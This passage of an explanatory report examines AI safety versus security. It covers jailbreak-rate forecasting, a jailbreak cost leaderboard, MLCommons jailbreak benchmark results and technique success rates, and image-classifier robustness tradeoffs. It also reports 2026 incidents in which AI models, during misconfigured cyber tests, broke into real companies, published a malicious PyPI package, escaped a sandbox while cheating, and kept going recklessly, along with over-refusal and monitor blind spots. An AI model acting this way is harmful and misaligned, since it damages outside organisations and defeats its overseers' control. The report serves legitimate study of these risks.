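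To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true chance in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent over all the sizes they tried. Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the chance 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

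Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, because that takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on complete answers. In some cases, no request in the first sample got useful instructions more than half the time, but a later request would. The method predicted this in 75 percent of those cases.

These results partly answer Ladkin. The requests came from a simulated attacker, and the chance that one succeeds is an ordinary probability. But the forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their approach after a refusal, and their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

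The method also needs warning signs in the test results. If the bank's wording works every time and similar wording never works, as with a well-made backdoor, a test of 1,000 requests will probably produce only zeros, and there will be no curve to extend.

### Errors that repeat

Rare errors also add up when nobody is attacking. In "Humanity's First Exam", the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when all sixteen answers to a group of questions had to be right. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, that average would have been much lower:

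$$0.969^{16} \approx 0.60$$

It was higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all eighteen models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four spatial puzzles, fifteen of the eighteen models failed on the same variant.

The clustering of errors on particular questions matters more to an attacker than the average error. An intermittent error is hard to exploit, but an attacker can reuse a question that a model always gets wrong, perhaps on a competitor's model too. Two models with the same average error can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

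### The price of a jailbreak

Security can also be measured by what an attack would cost, which doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. If each request to the bank's chatbot costs a cent, a thief who searches at random will spend $10,000 on average to find the wording. If the bank caps transfers at $500 and blocks an account after the first theft, the thief can expect to lose money.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated such costs for jailbreaks. With the research organisation FAR.AI, they tested leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tried 1,000 random combinations. They called a combination universal if it got usable answers to at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.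 One experienced tester also built 500 combinations by hand.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |

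The estimate imagines an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and tests only the promising ones further, on about a hundred. The cost is then roughly

$$\text{price per query} \times \text{queries per combination} \times \text{combinations per success}$$

Timm and colleagues raise the figure when the successful combinations are nearly identical, because it is harder to find any of ten versions of one trick by chance than any of ten different tricks.

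The lower limit of $14,200 is based on finding no working combination in a random sample of 1,000. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5 percent of the time, so the researchers assume that at most three in 1,000 work and convert that share into dollars. The limit applies only to random searches of this collection, and an attacker with a better idea might spend much less.

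The results for the two weaker models give a sense of how much a better idea helps an attacker. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 percent of random combinations were universal, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8 and 46 percent. The expert used the same collection of techniques and did not tailor the combinations to either model.

The dollar figures also depend on how the attacker is assumed to work. Without the quick first test, the estimated cost of a chemical weapons jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $307 to $3,300. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the costs changed but the ranking of the models didn't, so the ranking is the more trustworthy result. They say that for attackers without their tools, the figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate what an attack would cost.

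The researchers left out attacks that learn from a model's responses because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They think these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that had no failures. Their automatic graders also missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks in a sample checked by people, which makes models look safer than they are. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were accurate, so causing harm may take more work than getting an answer.

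### After a method gets out

Finding a method costs far more than using it. The first thief pays $10,000 on average to find the bank's wording, but if that thief posts it online, the next one pays a cent. The same applies to a $58 jailbreak. Timm and colleagues expect companies to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, while the technique behind a prompt often still works in a new form, so a patch raises the cost again, but probably not to its original level.

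| Part of the risk | How to estimate it | What happens once someone publishes the method |
|---|---|---|
| How often ordinary users trigger the failure | Count cases in records of use | No change among users who haven't heard of it |
| Chance that a given set of attempts succeeds | Test a sample and extrapolate | The estimate no longer applies, because people make different attempts |
| Cost of finding a method | Search with stated tools and a stated budget | Drops to almost nothing until there is a patch |
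| Number of people who try | Look at past attempts, at best | Can jump within hours |
| Harm from one success | Use the same analysis as for an accident | No change, unless attackers can pick worse targets |

A success rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks, such as the one MLCommons measures, belongs in the second row. Even an accurate rate does not measure how many people will attempt an attack.

The bank can nevertheless make a decision without knowing every figure. Let $\pi$ be the chance that somebody publishes the wording this year, and $B$ the number of thefts before the bank fixes the flaw. If we ignore thieves who keep the wording to themselves, the expected number of wrong transfers is

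$$Np + \pi B$$

The bank knows that $Np$ is 1,000. Suppose it estimates $B$ at 5,000, from the number of people likely to see the post and the time a fix would take. Theft is then the bigger problem if $\pi$ is above one in five. Nobody can measure $\pi$, but managers may be able to agree on whether it is above or below one in five. They can also reduce $B$, for example by holding each transfer for an hour so that customers can object. If that brings $B$ down to 500, accidents will outnumber thefts even if somebody is certain to publish the wording.

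## Does protection against accidents also protect against attacks?

A bank that holds every transfer for an hour protects its customers from their own clumsy wording and from thieves. If most defences worked like this, there would be little reason to treat safety and security separately, but someone would have to weigh the two if protecting against accidents made attacks worse, or the reverse. Researchers first studied how the two kinds of protection affect each other several years ago in image classifiers, and more recently in chatbots.

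### A broken defence that still helped

Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method from 2018, was meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples by training them to give similar scores to a picture and to an attacked version of it. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained this way, trying to make it give a particular wrong answer for each picture. Under these attacks, the network classified at most 0.6 percent of the pictures correctly.

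Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that the method was still useful against ordinary disturbances. They had built two tests from the ImageNet photographs. One adds fifteen kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and blur, at five strengths. The other turns each photograph into a sequence of more than thirty frames that differ slightly, for instance by getting gradually brighter, and measures how often the model changes its answer from one frame to the next:

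$$P\big(f(x_j) \neq f(x_{j-1})\big)$$

An ordinary classifier, ResNet-18, changed its answer 15.6 percent of the time as the picture gradually changed size. Training with the broken defence cut the average rate of changed answers by 41 percent on a version of this test with smaller pictures.

A defence can therefore fail against attackers and still reduce accidents. Qi and colleagues cite this result when they argue that refusal training still has value despite jailbreaks. But the test measures only how consistent a model's predictions are, so a car that misread a snowy stop sign as the same speed limit in every frame would get a perfect score.

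### Altered pictures and new photographs

Testing a model on summer photographs with computer-generated snow is also a poor substitute for testing it on photographs of real winter roads. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new, unaltered photographs.

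They had to allow for the fact that a more accurate model usually does better on every test. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard pictures and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new ones. Let $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ be the accuracy on the new pictures that ordinary models with the same standard score typically reach. The "effective robustness" of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

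If ordinary models that get 80 percent of the standard pictures right usually get 70 percent of the new ones right, then a model with the same score on the standard pictures that gets 75 percent of the new ones right has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Models' resistance to adversarial examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet test. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur had a correlation of 0.24 with the same measure, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

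Video was a partial exception. The researchers scored each model on the worst frame among about twenty neighbouring ones, which look nearly the same to a person. Models trained to resist attacks did better than expected, by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the training also made them less accurate in general. Among models of one common design, accuracy on the worst frames was still lower with the training than without it, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. A smaller drop in accuracy on difficult frames would be of little use to a carmaker if it occurred only because the sign reader was less accurate to begin with.

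Training on much more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues asked readers not to treat their results as a reason to stop research on adversarial examples, which they called a genuine security problem.

### How training against attacks can make accidents worse

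In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found a direct conflict between the two kinds of robustness and explained its cause. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which tend to accompany it. A stop sign's red octagon is a core feature, and the junction behind it is a spurious one.

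Their theory concerns linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results. Suppose the octagon and the junction always appear together in training and are equally informative. A model can put a weight of 1 on the octagon, or a weight of ½ on each. If an attacker can move the features by a total straight-line distance of $\varepsilon$, the most the attacker can change the score is

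$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$$

This is $\varepsilon$ for the model that uses only the octagon, but about $0.71\varepsilon$ for the model that uses both. Training against such an attacker therefore rewards the model for relying on the junction. When a road worker holds up a stop sign on a straight road, the model that uses both gets only half the usual evidence and may not stop.

The result depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, the largest possible change in the output is $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which is the same for both models. Relying on the junction then helps only if the junction feature varies over a larger range than the octagon feature, so that a change of $\varepsilon$ matters less.

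Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty image classifiers trained to resist attacks, using five datasets. These classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger when training had used the first kind of attacker. This is an example of the conflict that the technical report TR 5469 mentions but does not illustrate.

The conflict concerns only one kind of training, though, and a carmaker has other options. For example, a stored map of stop signs helps when a sign is covered by snow or altered with stickers, and it doesn't change what the classifier has learned.

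### Testing refusals twice

The paired tests from MLCommons help answer the same question for chatbots' refusals. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, a safety benchmark that sends a chatbot plainly worded hazardous requests and grades its answers. The score measures how often the chatbot gives harmful answers when nobody is trying to get round its safeguards. This is not exactly an accident rate, because the benchmark ignores the user's intent, and a person who asks plainly how to hurt someone may well mean it.

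The second benchmark rewrites such requests as jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe the first complete version in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They started with about 12,000 public requests from the safety benchmark and tried them on twelve systems. They kept requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two systems, then favoured those that most systems had handled safely. This left hazardous requests that a typical safeguard would catch, so that each jailbreak had a safeguard to defeat. Reviewers picked 24 requests for each of eleven hazards, or 264 in all.

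Each system received every request in its plain form and in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The same automatic judge, built from language models, graded all the answers. It gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it helped someone carry out the act. For most hazards, an answer that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe.

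The main result is the resilience gap, the fall in a model's share of safe answers when the same requests are rewritten as jailbreaks:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe share}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe share}_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

### Results of version 1.0

The researchers tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 percent of plain requests and 18.65 percent of jailbreaks.

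| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe answers, plain (%) | Unsafe answers, jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
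| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The models did best on plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, but jailbreaks increased unsafe answers the most for these same hazards. Under attack, the rates of unsafe answers for the eleven hazards were within eight percentage points of one another. A good score on plain requests about weapons is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle disguised ones. The rates for plain requests are also based on few answers. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56 percent is three unsafe answers out of 192.

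The average conceals a large difference between models. The three smaller ones, with at most 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. For the average over all eight to be 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly

$$\frac{8 \times 7.57 - 3 \times 21}{5} \approx -0.5$$

On average, jailbreaks did not change how often the larger models gave unsafe answers. Three of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues call the link with size preliminary because they tested few models. One of the small models had also helped to generate the prompts for one attack, which may have made the gap between its responses to jailbreaks and plain requests look larger. In another test, Giskard (2025), a company that sells AI testing, found differences in jailbreak resistance between developers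 that size alone could not explain.

The results also varied by type of jailbreak. Role-play and ready-made templates got unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, and requests for an answer in a fixed structure got them 32.8 percent of the time. Encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording each succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time, little more often than plain requests.

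### Comparison with version 0.5

In *AILuminate Security*, published a year earlier, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gap. They tested 39 unnamed text models on 1,200 requests, and the share of safe answers fell from 79.89 percent to 60.07 percent under attack, a drop of about 19.8 points. None of the 39 did better under attack, and 35 received a lower grade, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

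The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so their results don't show that chatbots became far more resistant in a year. The small models in version 1.0 had nearly the same average gap as the models in version 0.5, and the overall figure is lower because of the large models.

Both judges also made many mistakes. When people checked a sample of answers to jailbreaks, the judge in version 0.5 had passed 17.1 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones. For version 1.0 the figures were 16.4 and 37.9 percent. If the rates for version 1.0 applied to the whole benchmark and the true share of unsafe answers were $t$, the judge would report

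$$0.836\,t + 0.379\,(1-t)$$

With the error rates measured in the sample, the judge would have reported a rate of at least 37.9 percent, yet it reported only 18.65 percent under attack. It must have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark than in the sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more outright refusals, which are easy to grade. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as exact, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models against each other.

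### Models that did better under attack

A negative gap may be a sign of a strong defence, but it may also occur because the model can't interpret the rewritten request. If someone encodes a question about explosives and the model can't decode it, the answer will be harmless even if the model has no defence against the attack. A later model that decodes better could then be easier to jailbreak. The judge may also fail to decode a harmful answer and rate it as safe.

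The judge may also grade only part of what the model writes. The cloud company Ubicloud tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two of the three models with negative gaps, and found cases where the visible answer was acceptable but the written reasoning contained the forbidden material. Ubicloud points out that standard benchmarks grade only the visible answer. The source is a company blog post, but the point deserves checking because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

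Another possibility is that the model has learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. It might refuse to play a villain even if the villain's lines would be harmless. Such a model would do well on the jailbreak test, but it would also refuse harmless requests from novelists, drama teachers and anyone else who used a similar template, a problem called over-refusal. Maple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", and recommend reading safety scores together with ability scores.

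To find out whether a model reacts to the form of a request or to its content, researchers would have to vary both. The benchmark covers only half of the combinations:

| | Plain wording | Jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 11.08% unsafe answers | 18.65% unsafe answers |
| Harmless request | Not tested | Not tested |

Suppose two models refuse every harmful role-play request, but one also refuses 80 of 100 harmless ones and the other refuses two. They get the same score, although the first is useless to a drama teacher. Goel and colleagues list XSTest, an existing test of how often models refuse safe requests. Testing for this fault would also require putting harmless requests into the templates that jailbreakers use. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They expect that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features will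 lose few useful answers, but they have not yet measured this.

Whatever its cause, a negative gap doesn't mean that a model is safer against attackers than against ordinary users, because an attacker can always send the plain request. Let $u_{i0}$ be 1 if the plain version of request $i$ gets an unsafe answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{ik}$ record the same for its $k$ rewritten versions. Then

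$$\max(u_{i0}, u_{i1}, \dots, u_{ik}) \geq u_{i0}$$

A gap can be negative only because the benchmark averages over all the rewrites of a request, while an attacker needs just one that works. If eleven rewrites each succeeded independently 18.65 percent of the time, at least one would work for about 90 percent of requests. Rewrites of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be well above the published average.

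The size of the gap is also a poor guide to which model is safer. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30 percent of plain requests and 25 percent of jailbreaks has a negative gap. A model that does so for 1 percent and 4 percent has a positive gap but is much safer in both conditions.

### What the scores leave out

A good score on plain requests is useful because many people who ask for something harmful will not work hard to get it. It shows that the model usually recognises a harmful request when the wording is direct. It doesn't show what happens when a determined user rewrites the request, as the results for violent crimes make clear. Conversely, the three negative gaps suggest that a model that resists known jailbreaks can still answer plain requests that it should refuse.

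Version 1.0 sends each prompt on its own, so it doesn't measure attacks that develop over a conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models with both single prompts and conversations, and found weaknesses in all of them. A later report by Cisco, where Chang and colleagues work, compared the two kinds of attack on fifteen models. For GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.74 percent with single prompts to 24.68 percent in conversations, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10 to 73.35 percent. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results, but that interest doesn't easily explain the Nova Lite result. A buyer who ranked these models by single prompts could easily choose the wrong one for a service that involves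 long chatbot conversations.

The benchmark also leaves out images, agents that use tools, and closed models, which the cost-based AI Security Leaderboard covers. The benchmark uses only published or shared attack techniques, so a new technique could produce very different results.

Neither MLCommons test covers data poisoning. A chatbot with a backdoor could pass both, because neither the plain requests nor the known jailbreaks are likely to contain the trigger.

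## Who must act when an incident fits neither category?

Benchmark designers decide in advance which prompts count as attacks, but real incidents do not come already classified. In 2026 several AI companies learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The break-ins were attacks from the owners' point of view, although no person had intended them. If safety teams handle accidents and security teams handle attacks, it is unclear which team should have prevented the break-ins.

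### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well their models can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on the test network to retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises run with an outside testing firm, Irregular. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

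In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

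A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Models other than Claude have done this too. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests that Irregular ran with an unintended internet connection. In one case, it guessed passwords until one worked. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark broke into another company's systems, which Meta blamed on "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

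OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### Two diagnoses in six weeks

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers want. Claude had false information about where it was, and its task was to attack a target. On this account, the people who set up and check test environments had to act.

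In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Researchers had gone back to points in the record of the PyPI incident, edited what the model saw so that the internet looked more clearly real, and let it continue from there. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier part of the record. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system.

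Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it finish the task. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. On Anthropic's account, the people who train the model also had to act.

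Anthropic had by then started on both repairs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a new program that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation. They must also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. In training, Anthropic is trying to remove exercises that reward cheating. It suspects these exercises contributed to the incidents.

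The company also checked which of its existing defences would have worked. The filters meant to stop people using its public model, Claude Fable 5, for hacking would have blocked the three main incidents, but the company had switched such filters off for the tests to measure what the models could do. A newer monitor, designed to catch sabotage and recklessness by the model itself, would have missed the PyPI accident, which the filters would have blocked, because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real.

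All of this is Anthropic's account of its own failure, although the company has published the transcript of the PyPI incident and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The change of diagnosis makes the account more credible, because the second version is less flattering to Anthropic than the first.

### Labels and who they point to

Outsiders have classified the break-ins in several ways, and each label suggests that a different party is responsible. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor whose labels are generated automatically and don't represent its official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to a malfunction, which suggests that the developer is responsible. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) calls the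 Meta case the "use and malfunction" of a system that led to an attempted cyberattack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one supplier had built all of Anthropic's faulty tests. The programmer Simon Willison files such cases on his blog under a separate tag, "accidental-cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026).

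Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, when the intruder is an autonomous program. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the act requires intent and that, according to several law firms, no court has decided how to establish it when a program breaks in. In a civil case, the most obvious defendant would be the company that created the program. California's SB 53 doesn't fit the Claude cases well either, since nobody stole a model's weights and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened.

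The victims mainly needed someone to tell them about the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the first three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing it needed to change its passwords.

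Google heard about its May incidents from Irregular in late July. It says the affected companies were notified, but it did not disclose the incidents publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the break-ins in September. Google also says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules would apply to a break-in during a test whether anyone called it an accident or an attack.

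### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. An amended complaint from October 2025 alleges that OpenAI knowingly relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

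OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing the death and argued that, so far as anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the product as it was designed to work.

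The dispute is partly about whether a distressed teenager was an attacker. Adam sometimes got past a refusal by giving an innocent reason for his question, and his parents say ChatGPT had suggested this. The scheme proposed by Lin and colleagues treats plain and disguised requests differently, so it would split his conversations between the safety and security departments, sometimes from one message to the next.

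Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the line between safety and security blurs when users don't know they are asking for something the designers meant to prevent. Chatbots also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which gives everyone a reason to try again after a refusal. Someone who rewords a question may therefore have learned to do so from using the product.

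OpenAI's argument resembles the exclusion of "feature abuse" from the car standard ISO 21448, but California law gives manufacturers less protection. Misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise a jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. This foreseeability test is close to the one in Guide 51, which depends on whether the misuse was readily predictable. It is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a teenager in distress talking to a chatbot for hours, or rewording a question. OpenAI acknowledged only after Adam's death that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the admission doesn't establish what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

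Raine is now one of a group of coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 lawsuits to be coordinated at the end of January. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), which counts 12, adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The coordinated cases all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a defective product, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines.

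*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on 14 October, that the lawyers expect to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same day, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety. As evidence, they cite conversations that encouraged suicide and agents that commit computer crimes, including the Hugging Face break-in. A claim that a company misled its customers about safety depends little on whether the danger came from an accident, an attack or something in between.

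### Where the three views disagree

| Case | Line drawn by intent | Harm from any cause | Line drawn by what needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark break into companies during misconfigured tests | Safety, unless a model can intend an attack | Safety | Safety for the developer, security for the company broken into |
| OpenAI's models escape a sealed test and break into Hugging Face | Safety, with the same doubt about the model's intent | Safety | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face |
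| Raine, as the parents describe it | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Raine, as OpenAI describes it | Security, if getting round a refusal counts as an attack | Safety | Both |

Dividing incidents by intent works least well for the first two rows. No person meant any harm, so by that definition the break-ins were accidents. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. If that counts as intent, the label depends on what went on inside the model. Anthropic took six weeks to reach a provisional answer about that, using methods few other organisations have, and that is too long for a victim to wait for help.

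Every entry in the third column is the same. "Safety" there covers a wrong network setting, a flaw in training and a conversation with a child. That helps in deciding whether a company is accountable for an event, but not which employee should deal with it.

The view in the last column handles the break-ins best, because it allows one event to be a safety failure for one organisation and a security failure for another. Anthropic had endangered outsiders, and the company that lost its credentials had suffered an intrusion, which its security staff had to deal with just as if a criminal had been responsible. The view needs a small amendment to cover this case, because Qi and colleagues wrote about malicious outsiders and Claude was an outsider without obvious malice.

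Singhal would object to every row that names only a model. In Singhal's view, a model that "goes rogue" has exceeded a limit that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee, so responsibility should be traced to everyone who shaped the result, according to what they knew and could change. For the Claude incidents, that would include whoever left the connection open, whoever wrote that there was no connection, and whoever approved the training exercises. This guides action better than a single label, though it would give a victim a long list of people to contact.

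### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these labels less important in compensation claims over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Singhal notes that it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. People who suffer injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, although courts may presume some of this when the evidence is very technical.

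Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and relevant safety requirements, among them "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Weak protection against attackers can therefore make a product defective. The AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity, but an injured person suing under the Directive can bring the same claim for a failure of either.

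Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and the act of a third party together cause the damage. The Directive's recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause a self-driving car to misread it and injure a pedestrian, whose losses come to €100,000. If the car was defective, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian the whole sum, even if a court would put most of the blame on the person who placed the stickers. The manufacturer can try to recover money from that person afterwards.

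The pedestrian still has to show that the car was defective, and the Directive doesn't specify how well a sign reader must withstand stickers placed on signs. A manufacturer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect protection from every attack. The dispute would then be about how much resistance is reasonable, and the manufacturer can no longer win it just by pointing out that there was an attacker.

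The same article treats the victim's own conduct differently, allowing a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. A case like Raine would therefore raise the old question in Europe too, because the person who got round the safeguard is also the person who was harmed. The recitals give the family's side some support, since they count misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances as foreseeable use and mention the foreseeable behaviour of children.

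The Directive would do little for the companies that the models broke into. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The companies would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also sorts the American options by the kind of wrong. It considers unauthorised access a possible claim in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It suggests breach of contract for a separate incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given an agent internet access, because the agent had violated the terms of the software site GitHub.

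### Which reports companies pay for

Whether a company wants to hear about a problem also depends on how the problem is labeled. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately. Each company publishes a scope that lists what it will pay for. The large AI developers have had to decide whether to include jailbreaks on that list.

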